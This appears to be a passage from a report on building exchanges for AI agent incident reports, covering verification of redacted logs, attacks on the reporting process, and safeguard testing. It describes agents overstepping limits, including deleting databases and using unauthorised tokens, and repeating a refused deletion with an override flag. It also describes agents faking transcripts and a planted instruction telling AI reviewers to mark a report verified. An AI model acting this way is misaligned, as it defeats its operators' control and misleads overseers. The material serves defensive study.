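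Atherton and McGregor are stricter about blocked actions, counting an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Rule DB-07 is part of the agent's harness, so editors would probably not list Tarn Ledger's near miss as an incident, although they might file it as an "issue", their category for hazards without a qualifying event. The case for listing it as an incident would be stronger if the agent had got past every safeguard on its own side and the cloud provider had then refused the token.

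### Checking a report that has no public source

Tarn Ledger could create a public source by posting the report on its own website. This would name the company, which the redaction was meant to prevent, and would show only that Tarn Ledger had made the claim. Redaction causes the same difficulty for any exchange, because the details that identify a company are often the ones an outsider would use to check its account.

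Users sometimes share their own evidence. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) analysed more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and counted 698 incidents in which AI systems appeared to pursue unwanted goals or conceal what they were doing. They consider public links to chatbot conversations highly reliable because users can't doctor them. Evidence about agents that work outside a chat window mostly comes as screenshots, which are much easier to fake. An exchange should therefore ask for part of the raw log, which it can corroborate in four ways.

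| Method | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | The report matches the evidence file | Whether the file is complete and genuine |
| Cryptographic commitment | The file has not changed since a known date | Whether its contents were true |
| Verified submitter | A particular organisation sent the report | Whether its account is accurate |
| Confidence label | Readers know which checks the exchange made | Everything the exchange did not check |

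**Confidential inspection** is the most informative. An inspector can compare the report with the exact call, the refusal and the steps before and after. The Decoder reports that, for serious incidents, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Tarn Ledger couldn't offer most of this because it doesn't own the model, and a single blocked deletion wouldn't justify it. The inspector's independence still matters. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation. An exchange could pay inspectors from membership fees so that they don't depend on the company they inspect.

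**A cryptographic commitment**, such as the last hash in the evidence file's chain, fixes the file's contents without revealing them to the exchange, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* explains. The company has to commit to the unredacted original. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that if a system redacts log entries as it writes them, the commitment covers something other than what happened, and an auditor can't tell what is missing.

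*PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, makes it possible to reveal one action at a time. For each decision about a tool call, the recorder picks a fresh random value, called a salt, and calculates

commitment = HMAC(salt, H(tool, arguments))

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a keyed hash with the salt as its key. To prove what the refused call was, Tarn Ledger would give the exchange that call's salt and arguments. The exchange would repeat the calculation and compare the codes. Every call has its own salt, so this reveals nothing about the others. In *PCM*, only the agent receives the salt, so Tarn Ledger would have to change the design and keep a copy in its evidence file.

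A company could still show different files to the exchange and to a regulator. A draft specification on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, would prevent this with a shared log that guarantees everyone the same version of the evidence. A company could also commit to a false file, which no mechanism of this kind prevents. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future systems could prove that an event occurred and matched a policy without revealing its content. An exchange could then confirm that DB-07 had refused a call without seeing the call.

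**Verifying the submitter** takes less work. A reviewer can phone the company on a number found independently and ask for confirmation from a company account. The exchange can then delete the sender's identity, much as NASA returns a pilot's details, and give the sender a random code to prove that a later correction comes from the same source. Once the identity is deleted, the exchange can't ask follow-up questions.

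A confidence label adds no evidence, but it helps keep readers from treating every record as equally well supported. A short list of what the exchange checked is more useful than a general rating such as "medium". A sensible minimum is for the exchange to verify every submitter, require a commitment to the evidence file, and inspect the file only for severe or disputed events.

### Duplicates, facts and claims

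Public registries combine several accounts of one event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a later article or lawsuit to the existing incident. Kumar and colleagues also merge accounts of the same event. They record a vulnerability and a later attack separately only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about real harm.

Redaction makes duplicates harder to recognise. If Tarn Ledger and the agent's developer both reported the September deletion, their reports might use different pseudonyms and share only the quarter in which it happened. The exchange can confidentially ask each sender for the exact time and compare the answers. Curators should also be able to undo a merge. The AI Incident Database's tool for merging the names of companies and systems has no ordinary way to do so.

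The curator then marks where each statement came from. *PCM* treats a record as attested only if someone or something other than the agent determined its content, such as a person's authenticated approval. An agent can't make its own account attested by labeling it that way. Tarn Ledger's redacted record already labels the agent's explanation as a claim and the likely damage as an estimate, so the curator only has to keep those labels.

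A report's wording should match the evidence for each claim. Atherton and McGregor use "reportedly" or "allegedly" for disputed claims, state a regulator's formal finding directly, and continue to call wrongdoing alleged after a settlement without an admission. After reviewing more than 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues concluded in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025) that uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable, including uncertainty about causes and technical details. An exchange should therefore accept "unknown" as an ordinary answer. In the Agent Incident Registry, the field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. Companies with evidence files could fill it in, which is a good reason to accept private reports even though they take work to check.

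### Attacks on the reporting process

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that people and agents may attack the reporting system itself. An agent might **manipulate its logs**, or an attacker who knows the reporting rules might design an attack that leaves nothing reportable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came close to this. Wijk and colleagues found that they had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, although by 13 July they had not found a way to alter earlier entries. A commitment is no help if an entry was false from the start. A second log from a system outside the agent's control helps, but for a call that the harness refused, the harness's log may be the only one.

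An attacker might also **stage an attack to force disclosure**. For example, someone could send a company's agent a malicious email, expecting a safeguard to stop it, and then read the public report to learn which filter did. The security reviewer should compare the report with what the attacker already knew and remove any new information that would help them.

**False submissions** can expose a competitor's figures even when an exchange publishes only totals and averages. In this invented example, an exchange publishes the average number of client firms at risk in each sector that has at least five reports. Tarn Ledger is the only genuine payroll company to report that quarter, and it supplies its exact figure, 212, in confidence. A competitor files four false payroll reports, each claiming 10 clients. The exchange publishes an average of 50.4, and the competitor calculates

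(5 × 50.4) − (4 × 10) = 252 − 40 = 212.

The minimum of five reports gave no protection because the competitor had written four of them. If the exchange counted only verified, independent organisations, it would have one payroll report and would publish nothing. It could also add random noise to its totals. The standard method is differential privacy, which sets the amount of noise by how much one report could change the total. If a report can add as many as 500 clients, a common setting gives an average error of 500, which hides Tarn Ledger's figure but makes a total of 252 meaningless. On a total of 50,000 the same error is 1%, so noise suits large collections.

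A dishonest employee or a compromised agent could hide confidential data in a report, for example in invisible characters or tiny changes to an image. Pustozerova and colleagues note that longer reports leave more room for this. A form with 16 fields and four fixed options per field can carry at most 32 bits, enough for four letters, while a full trace could conceal a whole document. Converting the report to plain text and discarding attachments removes many hiding places, although someone could still encode a message in the choice of words.

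Finally, an exchange may use **compromised agents as reviewers**. An attacker could manipulate an agent that files or analyses reports into leaking one submission or inserting text into another. A model that sorts submissions should therefore have no tools or network access, see one submission at a time and choose from a fixed list of answers, and a person should make the decision. Atherton and McGregor similarly require editors who use AI to open the source behind every generated quotation, date or web address.

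### Text that another agent might obey

Text copied from a trace can be dangerous after publication. If a report quotes the planted instructions from a stopped prompt injection, another company's agent may read the report while researching the problem and follow those instructions. The Agent Incident Registry offers its records in formats that software can load directly, so agents are likely readers.

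The safest public version describes the planted text without quoting it, such as "The web page told the agent to send its access token to an outside address." If other companies need the exact words for testing, the exchange can put them in a separate restricted file, encoded so that nobody reads them by accident. The exchange should also remove hidden characters and disable links. Quotation marks and a warning are not enough, because the model receives them in the same stream of text as the instructions. Encoding doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent may decode the file.

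Before publication, the exchange can ask several agents with fake tools to summarise the report and check whether any tries to carry out an instruction in it. Passing this test doesn't prove that the text is harmless to every future model. The risk also depends on how much source text a registry republishes. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to preserve the complete substantive text of a source, while Kumar and colleagues include only short excerpts and no new attack code.

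### Replies, identifiers and corrections

A company named in a report should see the passages about it before publication. The AI Incident Database's final checklist has no such step, which is understandable when the sources are already public, but an exchange that publishes a private report may be the first to make the accusation. The exchange should consult the sender before contacting the company, because asking a developer about an unusual event may reveal which customer reported it. It could then give the company ten working days to respond, print any reply beside the report, and publish without one if the company stays silent. The company should be able to correct errors but not veto publication.

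A stable identifier lets people cite the same record after its title or contents change. The Agent Incident Registry never reuses its identifiers, and a renamed record's old address redirects to the new one.

If later evidence undermines a central claim, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the record, or to reclassify or remove it if they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved. An exchange that withdraws a report should leave a dated notice at the same identifier and give the reason where privacy allows. But it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The AI Incident Database offers its whole collection for download, so a name that editors miss before publication may remain on other people's computers after it is removed from the database.

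### Two submissions

Tarn Ledger sends the pattern version of its report to an invented exchange as a word-processor file. The privacy reviewer finds J. Okafor's name in the file's properties and asks for the report in plain text. The evidence reviewer phones the company's main number to confirm who sent the report, then asks for the salt and arguments of the refused call. The salt and arguments match a commitment that Tarn Ledger deposited with its auditor the day after the event.

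The curator finds a July report in which another company's agent repeated a refused deletion. It describes a different event, so the curator links the two records without merging them. Tarn Ledger had written that its agent "ignored" the rule and that a recent software update had caused the agent to search home folders. The curator replaces "ignored" with "repeated the call with an override flag" and marks the claim about the update as unconfirmed. The developer replies that the update didn't change file access, and Tarn Ledger drops the claim. The editor publishes the report as NM-2026-0147, with this label: "Submitter verified. Refused call matches commitment of 15 September 2026. Damage estimate not checked."

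The other submission comes from a free email account. The sender claims that a hospital's scheduling agent tried 40 times to send patient records to an outside server and that a firewall blocked every attempt. The sender names the agent's developer, attaches a 900-page trace and asks the exchange to publish all of it.

The privacy reviewer finds two patients' names and restricts access to the file. A search for hidden characters uncovers a line telling AI reviewers to mark the report as verified. The trace also lists a software version that the developer released a week after the supposed event. A wrong date could explain the version number, but an instruction to the exchange's reviewers is hard to explain as an honest mistake. The evidence reviewer asks for the firewall's log or a contact at the hospital, and the sender provides neither.

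The evidence reviewer rejects the report and tells the sender what evidence would reopen the case. The exchange leaves the event out of its totals and publishes nothing about the developer. It tells the hospital's privacy office what it received, because the patients may be real even if the event is not, and then deletes the trace. It keeps the file's hash and the reason for the rejection so that staff will recognise the file if someone sends it again.

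## Turning records into better safeguards

A published report helps prevent failures only if someone changes a system because of it. Suppose an engineer at Corran Freight, an invented shipping company, reads NM-2026-0147, the public record of Tarn Ledger's blocked deletion. Corran uses a different coding agent and has never lost a database. She wants to know whether the same thing could happen at Corran and, if so, how to stop it without blocking ordinary work.

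### From record to test

She first codes the mechanism by sorting the event into standard categories, so that she can find similar events. Kumar and colleagues provide a usable set of categories in the Agent Incident Registry. The last row of the table uses a category from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks.

| Field | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System | Coding agent | Stated in the record |
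| Trigger | No adversary | Reviewer found no planted instructions |
| Who acted | The agent | Nobody asked it to delete a production database |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | It ran commands without approval, within a task the user had set |
| Realised harm | No | A rule refused the call |
| Mechanism | Identity and privilege abuse | It used a token that nobody had given it for the job |

A search for "payroll" would miss the PocketOS deletion, even though it matches every row except the one for harm. A search by trigger and system should find it, along with a July 2025 event in which a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes. Users had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing.

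She can also use MIT's AI Incident Tracker to filter the AI Incident Database by cause and severity. A language model assigns the labels, and MIT advises readers to treat patterns in them as indicative only, but they are good enough for finding cases to read.

The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to the cloud provider, so a rule that looks for a particular database command might have missed it. At Replit, a written instruction failed to protect the database. Her test should therefore give the agent more than one way to delete the database, and one version should rely only on a written instruction to prevent the deletion.

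She can base the set-up on Tarn Ledger's report, with a decoy database and decoy tokens. The tools should be fake too. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test suite for agents that manage computer networks, is a good example to follow. Its mock tools change no real equipment, and for each call they record the tool, its arguments, the safeguard's decision and the final action.

She would learn very little from one run per version. Reid and colleagues warn that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and that it often matters more whether a model succeeds consistently than whether it can succeed at all. She first writes down what counts as a failure, then words the clean-up request in ten ways and runs each wording 20 times. She also runs a version in which the original token still works. If the agent leaves the production database alone in that version, the expired token is probably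 part of the cause.

In this invented example, Corran's agent finds the full-control token in 46 of the 200 main runs and tries to delete the production database in 24. An existing rule stops 15 of these attempts. The other nine succeed because the agent uses a database client that the rule doesn't cover, the same gap that Tarn Ledger found in DB-07.

### Changing the safeguard without blocking ordinary work

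Fixes that depend on people remembering to do something tend to be the weakest. *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, 2022) applies a scale used in medicine that rates actions by how little they rely on memory. Barcode checks on medicines count as strong, and asking one nurse to check another's pump settings counts as weak. At Corran, reminding staff to leave approval prompts on would be weak. Configuring the database server to require a person's approval for every production deletion would be strong, because it works whichever tool sends the request and however the user has set the prompts.

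The engineer makes that change and revokes Corran's old full-control tokens. She also wants to stop agents from picking up stray credentials, so she drafts two versions of a rule. The broad version blocks every settings file outside the project folder. The narrow version blocks such a file only if a scanner finds a credential in it.

She reruns the 200 tests with each version. She also checks each version against 100,000 permitted tool calls from the past month to look for false blocks. Both versions include the server's approval step.

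| | Before | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs in which the agent got the token | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| Test runs in which it tried to delete production | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Test runs in which the deletion succeeded | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Past permitted calls the new rule would block | – | 1,200 | 15 |

The narrow rule is the better choice as long as the server's check stays in place. It would wrongly block only 0.015% of permitted calls. It missed the token twice because the scanner didn't recognise one format, but the server refused the deletion that followed. The broad rule does better in the first three rows, but it would wrongly block 1.2% of permitted calls, three times the rate Anthropic measured for its whole classifier, and frustrated users might switch safeguards off.

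Neither result proves the problem is solved. With no successful deletions in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). The check on past calls also can't show what an agent would do after a false block, so she should first run the rule for a week in a mode that logs the calls it would have blocked but lets them through.

Published tests of safeguards often have less evidence on false blocks than on attacks. *NetInjectBench* includes ten scenarios in which someone has approved the change, so a safeguard that blocks it is wrong. Running these on three models gives 30 trials, and a safeguard that made no false blocks in 30 trials could still have a false-block rate of nearly 10%. Three of the defences ran only on the 80 attack scenarios, so their results don't show whether they block approved work.

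Corran should keep the test and rerun it whenever the model, the harness or the rule changes. It should also tell the exchange that the failure appeared in 24 of 200 runs on a different product, that an approval step at the server stopped it, and that a rule tied to one command did not. The exchange may have deleted the submitter's identity, but it can still attach the result to NM-2026-0147, where Tarn Ledger will see it. A failed attempt to reproduce the event would be worth attaching too.

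This step is easy to skip, but it affects whether anyone reports again. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026), a Flight Safety Foundation article, says that how well voluntary aviation reporting works depends on whether reporters believe someone will respond meaningfully.

### Failures that attack tests miss

Corran might reasonably have expected a standard security test to have found this weakness already. Kumar and colleagues checked how far one well-known test suite, *InjecAgent* (2024), covers the kinds of failure in their registry.

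InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a doctor, and the tool that fetches the reviews returns text containing an attacker's command. The suite pairs each of 17 user tasks with each of 62 attacker goals, 30 that do direct harm and 32 that steal data, for a total of 1,054 cases. GPT-4 helped write the cases, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

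Kumar and colleagues sort agent systems into twelve types, or "surfaces". They matched InjecAgent's user tasks to three of them: office assistants and browser agents, with 434 cases each, and coding agents, with 186. The other nine types, including agents with long-term memory and groups of agents working together, have no cases. An attacker triggers all 1,054 cases, while 92 records in the registry's full catalogue involve no attacker.

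The lack of cases without an attacker is the firmer finding, because it follows directly from InjecAgent's design. The "three of twelve" figure depends on how Kumar and colleagues drew the categories and matched the tasks. They note that InjecAgent's generic harness could count as a fourth type, but they left it out. Their employer also sells agent-security products, so it has an interest in finding gaps in free tests. InjecAgent was designed to measure resistance to planted instructions, so these gaps are not a fault in it. They become a problem when a company treats a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general, because Corran's agent could have passed all 1,054 cases and still deleted the database.

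Other suites test more but leave much the same gap, because the danger in their safety tests still comes from an attacker or the user. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, and every security case involves an attacker. AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests from users. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) surveys newer work in which attackers plant malicious text in web pages, tool descriptions or an agent's memory.

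Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures that involve no attacker by varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and its recovery from errors. Corran's test varies all four, through the vague request, the expired token, the full-control credential and the refused call. The registry can supply more ideas for such tests. But Kumar and colleagues warn against using its record counts to set priorities, so the 92 records don't justify devoting 19% of a test suite to these failures.

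### What the counts cannot show

Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends heavily on who publishes, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures cause harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

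Approval prompts may prevent harm, but these records can't establish it. The share of records with realised harm is 8% for agents that need approval for important actions and 54% for fully autonomous ones, but the two groups contain different mixes of record types. Only two of the 25 approval-gated records describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records. The rest of the approval-gated records are researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which almost never involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the shares with realised harm became 41% and 45%.

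Ranking vendors by their number of records fails for a similar reason. A developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will have more records than one that doesn't publish. The registry also can't be used to measure how well safeguards work, because 390 of its 487 records lack information on what the safeguards did.

An exchange or a single company can interpret incident reports better if it knows how many runs its agents made and what share of events people report. In this invented example, reports double from one year to the next.

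| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 40 |
| Agent runs | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of events reported | 50% | 80% |
| Estimated events | 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 | 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 |
| Estimated events per 10,000 runs | 40 | 12.5 |

Reports doubled and the estimated number of events rose by a quarter, but the estimated rate fell by more than two-thirds. A journalist who saw only the first row would report that the agents were becoming more dangerous.

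The weak point is that somebody has to estimate the share of events reported. If the true share in the second year was 25%, there were 160 events and the rate stayed at 40. Hospitals have never established this share precisely. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* cites other studies in which 4% to 50% of adverse events were reported. If the same range applied here, the second year's 40 reports could represent anywhere from 80 to 1,000 events.

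To estimate the share of events that get reported, a company can search for events by another method and count how many of them were reported. *Incident reporting systems*, a study of two hospital divisions, cites a comparison in which the reporting system held only 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts. A company that runs agents can do the same by reading a random sample of full traces. It still has to check that the runs it compares are similar in difficulty, since 40,000 simple runs may produce fewer events than 10,000 difficult ones even if the agent hasn't changed.

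### Whether reporting makes anyone safer

Aviation has the best success stories. NASA describes pilots who used its reporting system to report a hazard from a solar power plant. NASA issued an alert, the plant's location was added to pilots' charts, and the plant's operators changed how they arranged some of the mirrors. The business aviation trade association NBAA (2019) describes a flight crew's report about the risk of running off the end of a runway at San Francisco, which led to a published safety alert. Both organisations have reason to speak well of reporting, and neither story establishes that the number of accidents fell, but both show that one detailed report can lead to a warning for everyone else.

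Aviation also provides an example of reports that nobody used. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reports that investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when commercial aeroplanes and helicopters had come close to each other there, out of 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 cases, or about one in every 11,000 operations, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

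The data came from a voluntary reporting system. The head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, said the FAA could have used it at any time, according to FlightGlobal. Gizmodo reports that staff reviewed the near-collisions case by case. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently, acted in time, or followed recommendations from local air traffic controllers. The NTSB included these failures in the accident's probable cause, along with the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach.

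These near misses pointed to the same danger as the collision, which supports collecting them. But an exchange that checks every report carefully without comparing reports with each other could miss a pattern, as the FAA did.

There is more research on incident reporting in hospitals, but the results are less encouraging. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviews 43 studies published since 1999. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' charts, and found no strong evidence that reporting was better. The other 35 looked at what changed after incidents were reported. Many hospitals had changed a procedure, but there was little evidence that patients did better or that managers had dealt with deeper causes.

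Some individual results are promising. At one hospital, reports led to a rule that two people check each medicine before dispensing it, and medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. A Chicago cancer department introduced checklists and pauses before radiotherapy, and reported far fewer treatments of the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. At Johns Hopkins, staff had kept up the improvements from 25 of 29 reports that won a "good catch" award. However, most studies described improvement work in one place without a proper comparison, and Stavropoulou and colleagues chose them for relevance without formally scoring their quality. A secure hospital in Wales measured its success by a fall in reported events, but staff could also have become less willing to report.

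Goekcimen and colleagues reviewed what hospitals did with reports, using 41 studies that covered 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals in 17 countries. Only 15 of the studies described any action to prevent a repeat. Thirteen of those gave a total of 118 examples of such actions, of which 27% were strong, 42% intermediate and 31% weak. Hospitals in the other studies may have acted without researchers writing about it. But the review also cites a Finnish study of 16,019 reports in which just 2.7%, or about 430, led to a written recommendation on preventing a recurrence.

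In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae attributes this to hospitals copying aviation's forms and databases without training investigators to match. Airlines had spent decades learning to investigate accidents before they set up reporting systems, so experienced investigators followed up on reports. Falls make up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports sent to England's national system, and Macrae argues that repeated reports of the same kind of event suggest a hospital is good at reporting but bad at learning from the reports. The Washington collision complicates his contrast because aviation had investigators, but his main point still holds, since nobody at the FAA turned those reports into a timely inquiry.

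Collecting reports is also expensive. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that reporting in Britain's National Health Service cost as much as employing 1,184 people solely to fill in forms. Pham, Girard and Pronovost, in *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, accept that reports can't be used to measure error rates or compare organisations, but think they are useful for finding hazards and sharing lessons. They recommend investigating fewer events more thoroughly and judging a reporting system by the changes it leads to.

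In an afternoon, Corran can run an agent on the same task 200 times under the old procedure and 200 times under the new one, which a hospital could never do with a patient. These tests can show whether a particular fix works under particular conditions, but not whether sharing reports between companies reduces harm overall. Answering that convincingly would require something like a comparison between companies that received a warning and similar ones that hadn't received it yet.

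### Measuring success

The number of reports is the easiest figure for an exchange to publish and probably the least useful. These four measures are better evidence of whether anyone has learned from the reports.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat events | Incidents matching an earlier warning, per 10,000 runs, at companies that received it | Two events may look alike but have different causes |
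| Time to warning | Median days from receiving a report to warning the people who can act | A quick warning may be wrong |
| Verified changes | Reports after which a company changed a safeguard and passed a rerun test, as a share of accepted reports | Companies may choose the easiest fixes |
| Privacy failures | Published reports from which someone identified a protected person or company | Zero may mean that nobody looked |

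Only actions that got through should count as repeat events. If Corran's server refuses five more deletions next year, the new safeguard is working, and counting those refusals as repeats would make it look like a failure. Refusals belong in a separate count, since a rise in attempts could still mean that a new model is more reckless.

An exchange should measure time to warning from when it receives a report, because it can't control how long a company takes to notice an event. It should also keep counting the time for reports that never lead to a warning. Otherwise, it could improve its median time by ignoring difficult reports.

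Suppose an exchange accepts 120 reports in a year. Companies say they changed something after 45 of them (38%), but only 18 of the changes have passed a rerun test. The exchange should publish 15% as its rate of verified changes and list the 38% separately as unverified. It should also state how many changes were strong, so that a reminder to staff doesn't count as much as a narrower permission. The rate will miss some good reports, because some readers will check their own systems and find nothing to fix.

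An exchange needs to test for privacy failures. It could choose 20 published reports at random each year, have an outsider repeat the re-identification test on them, and publish how many the outsider identified. Even one identification matters, because engineers who see a colleague exposed will be slower to send the next report.
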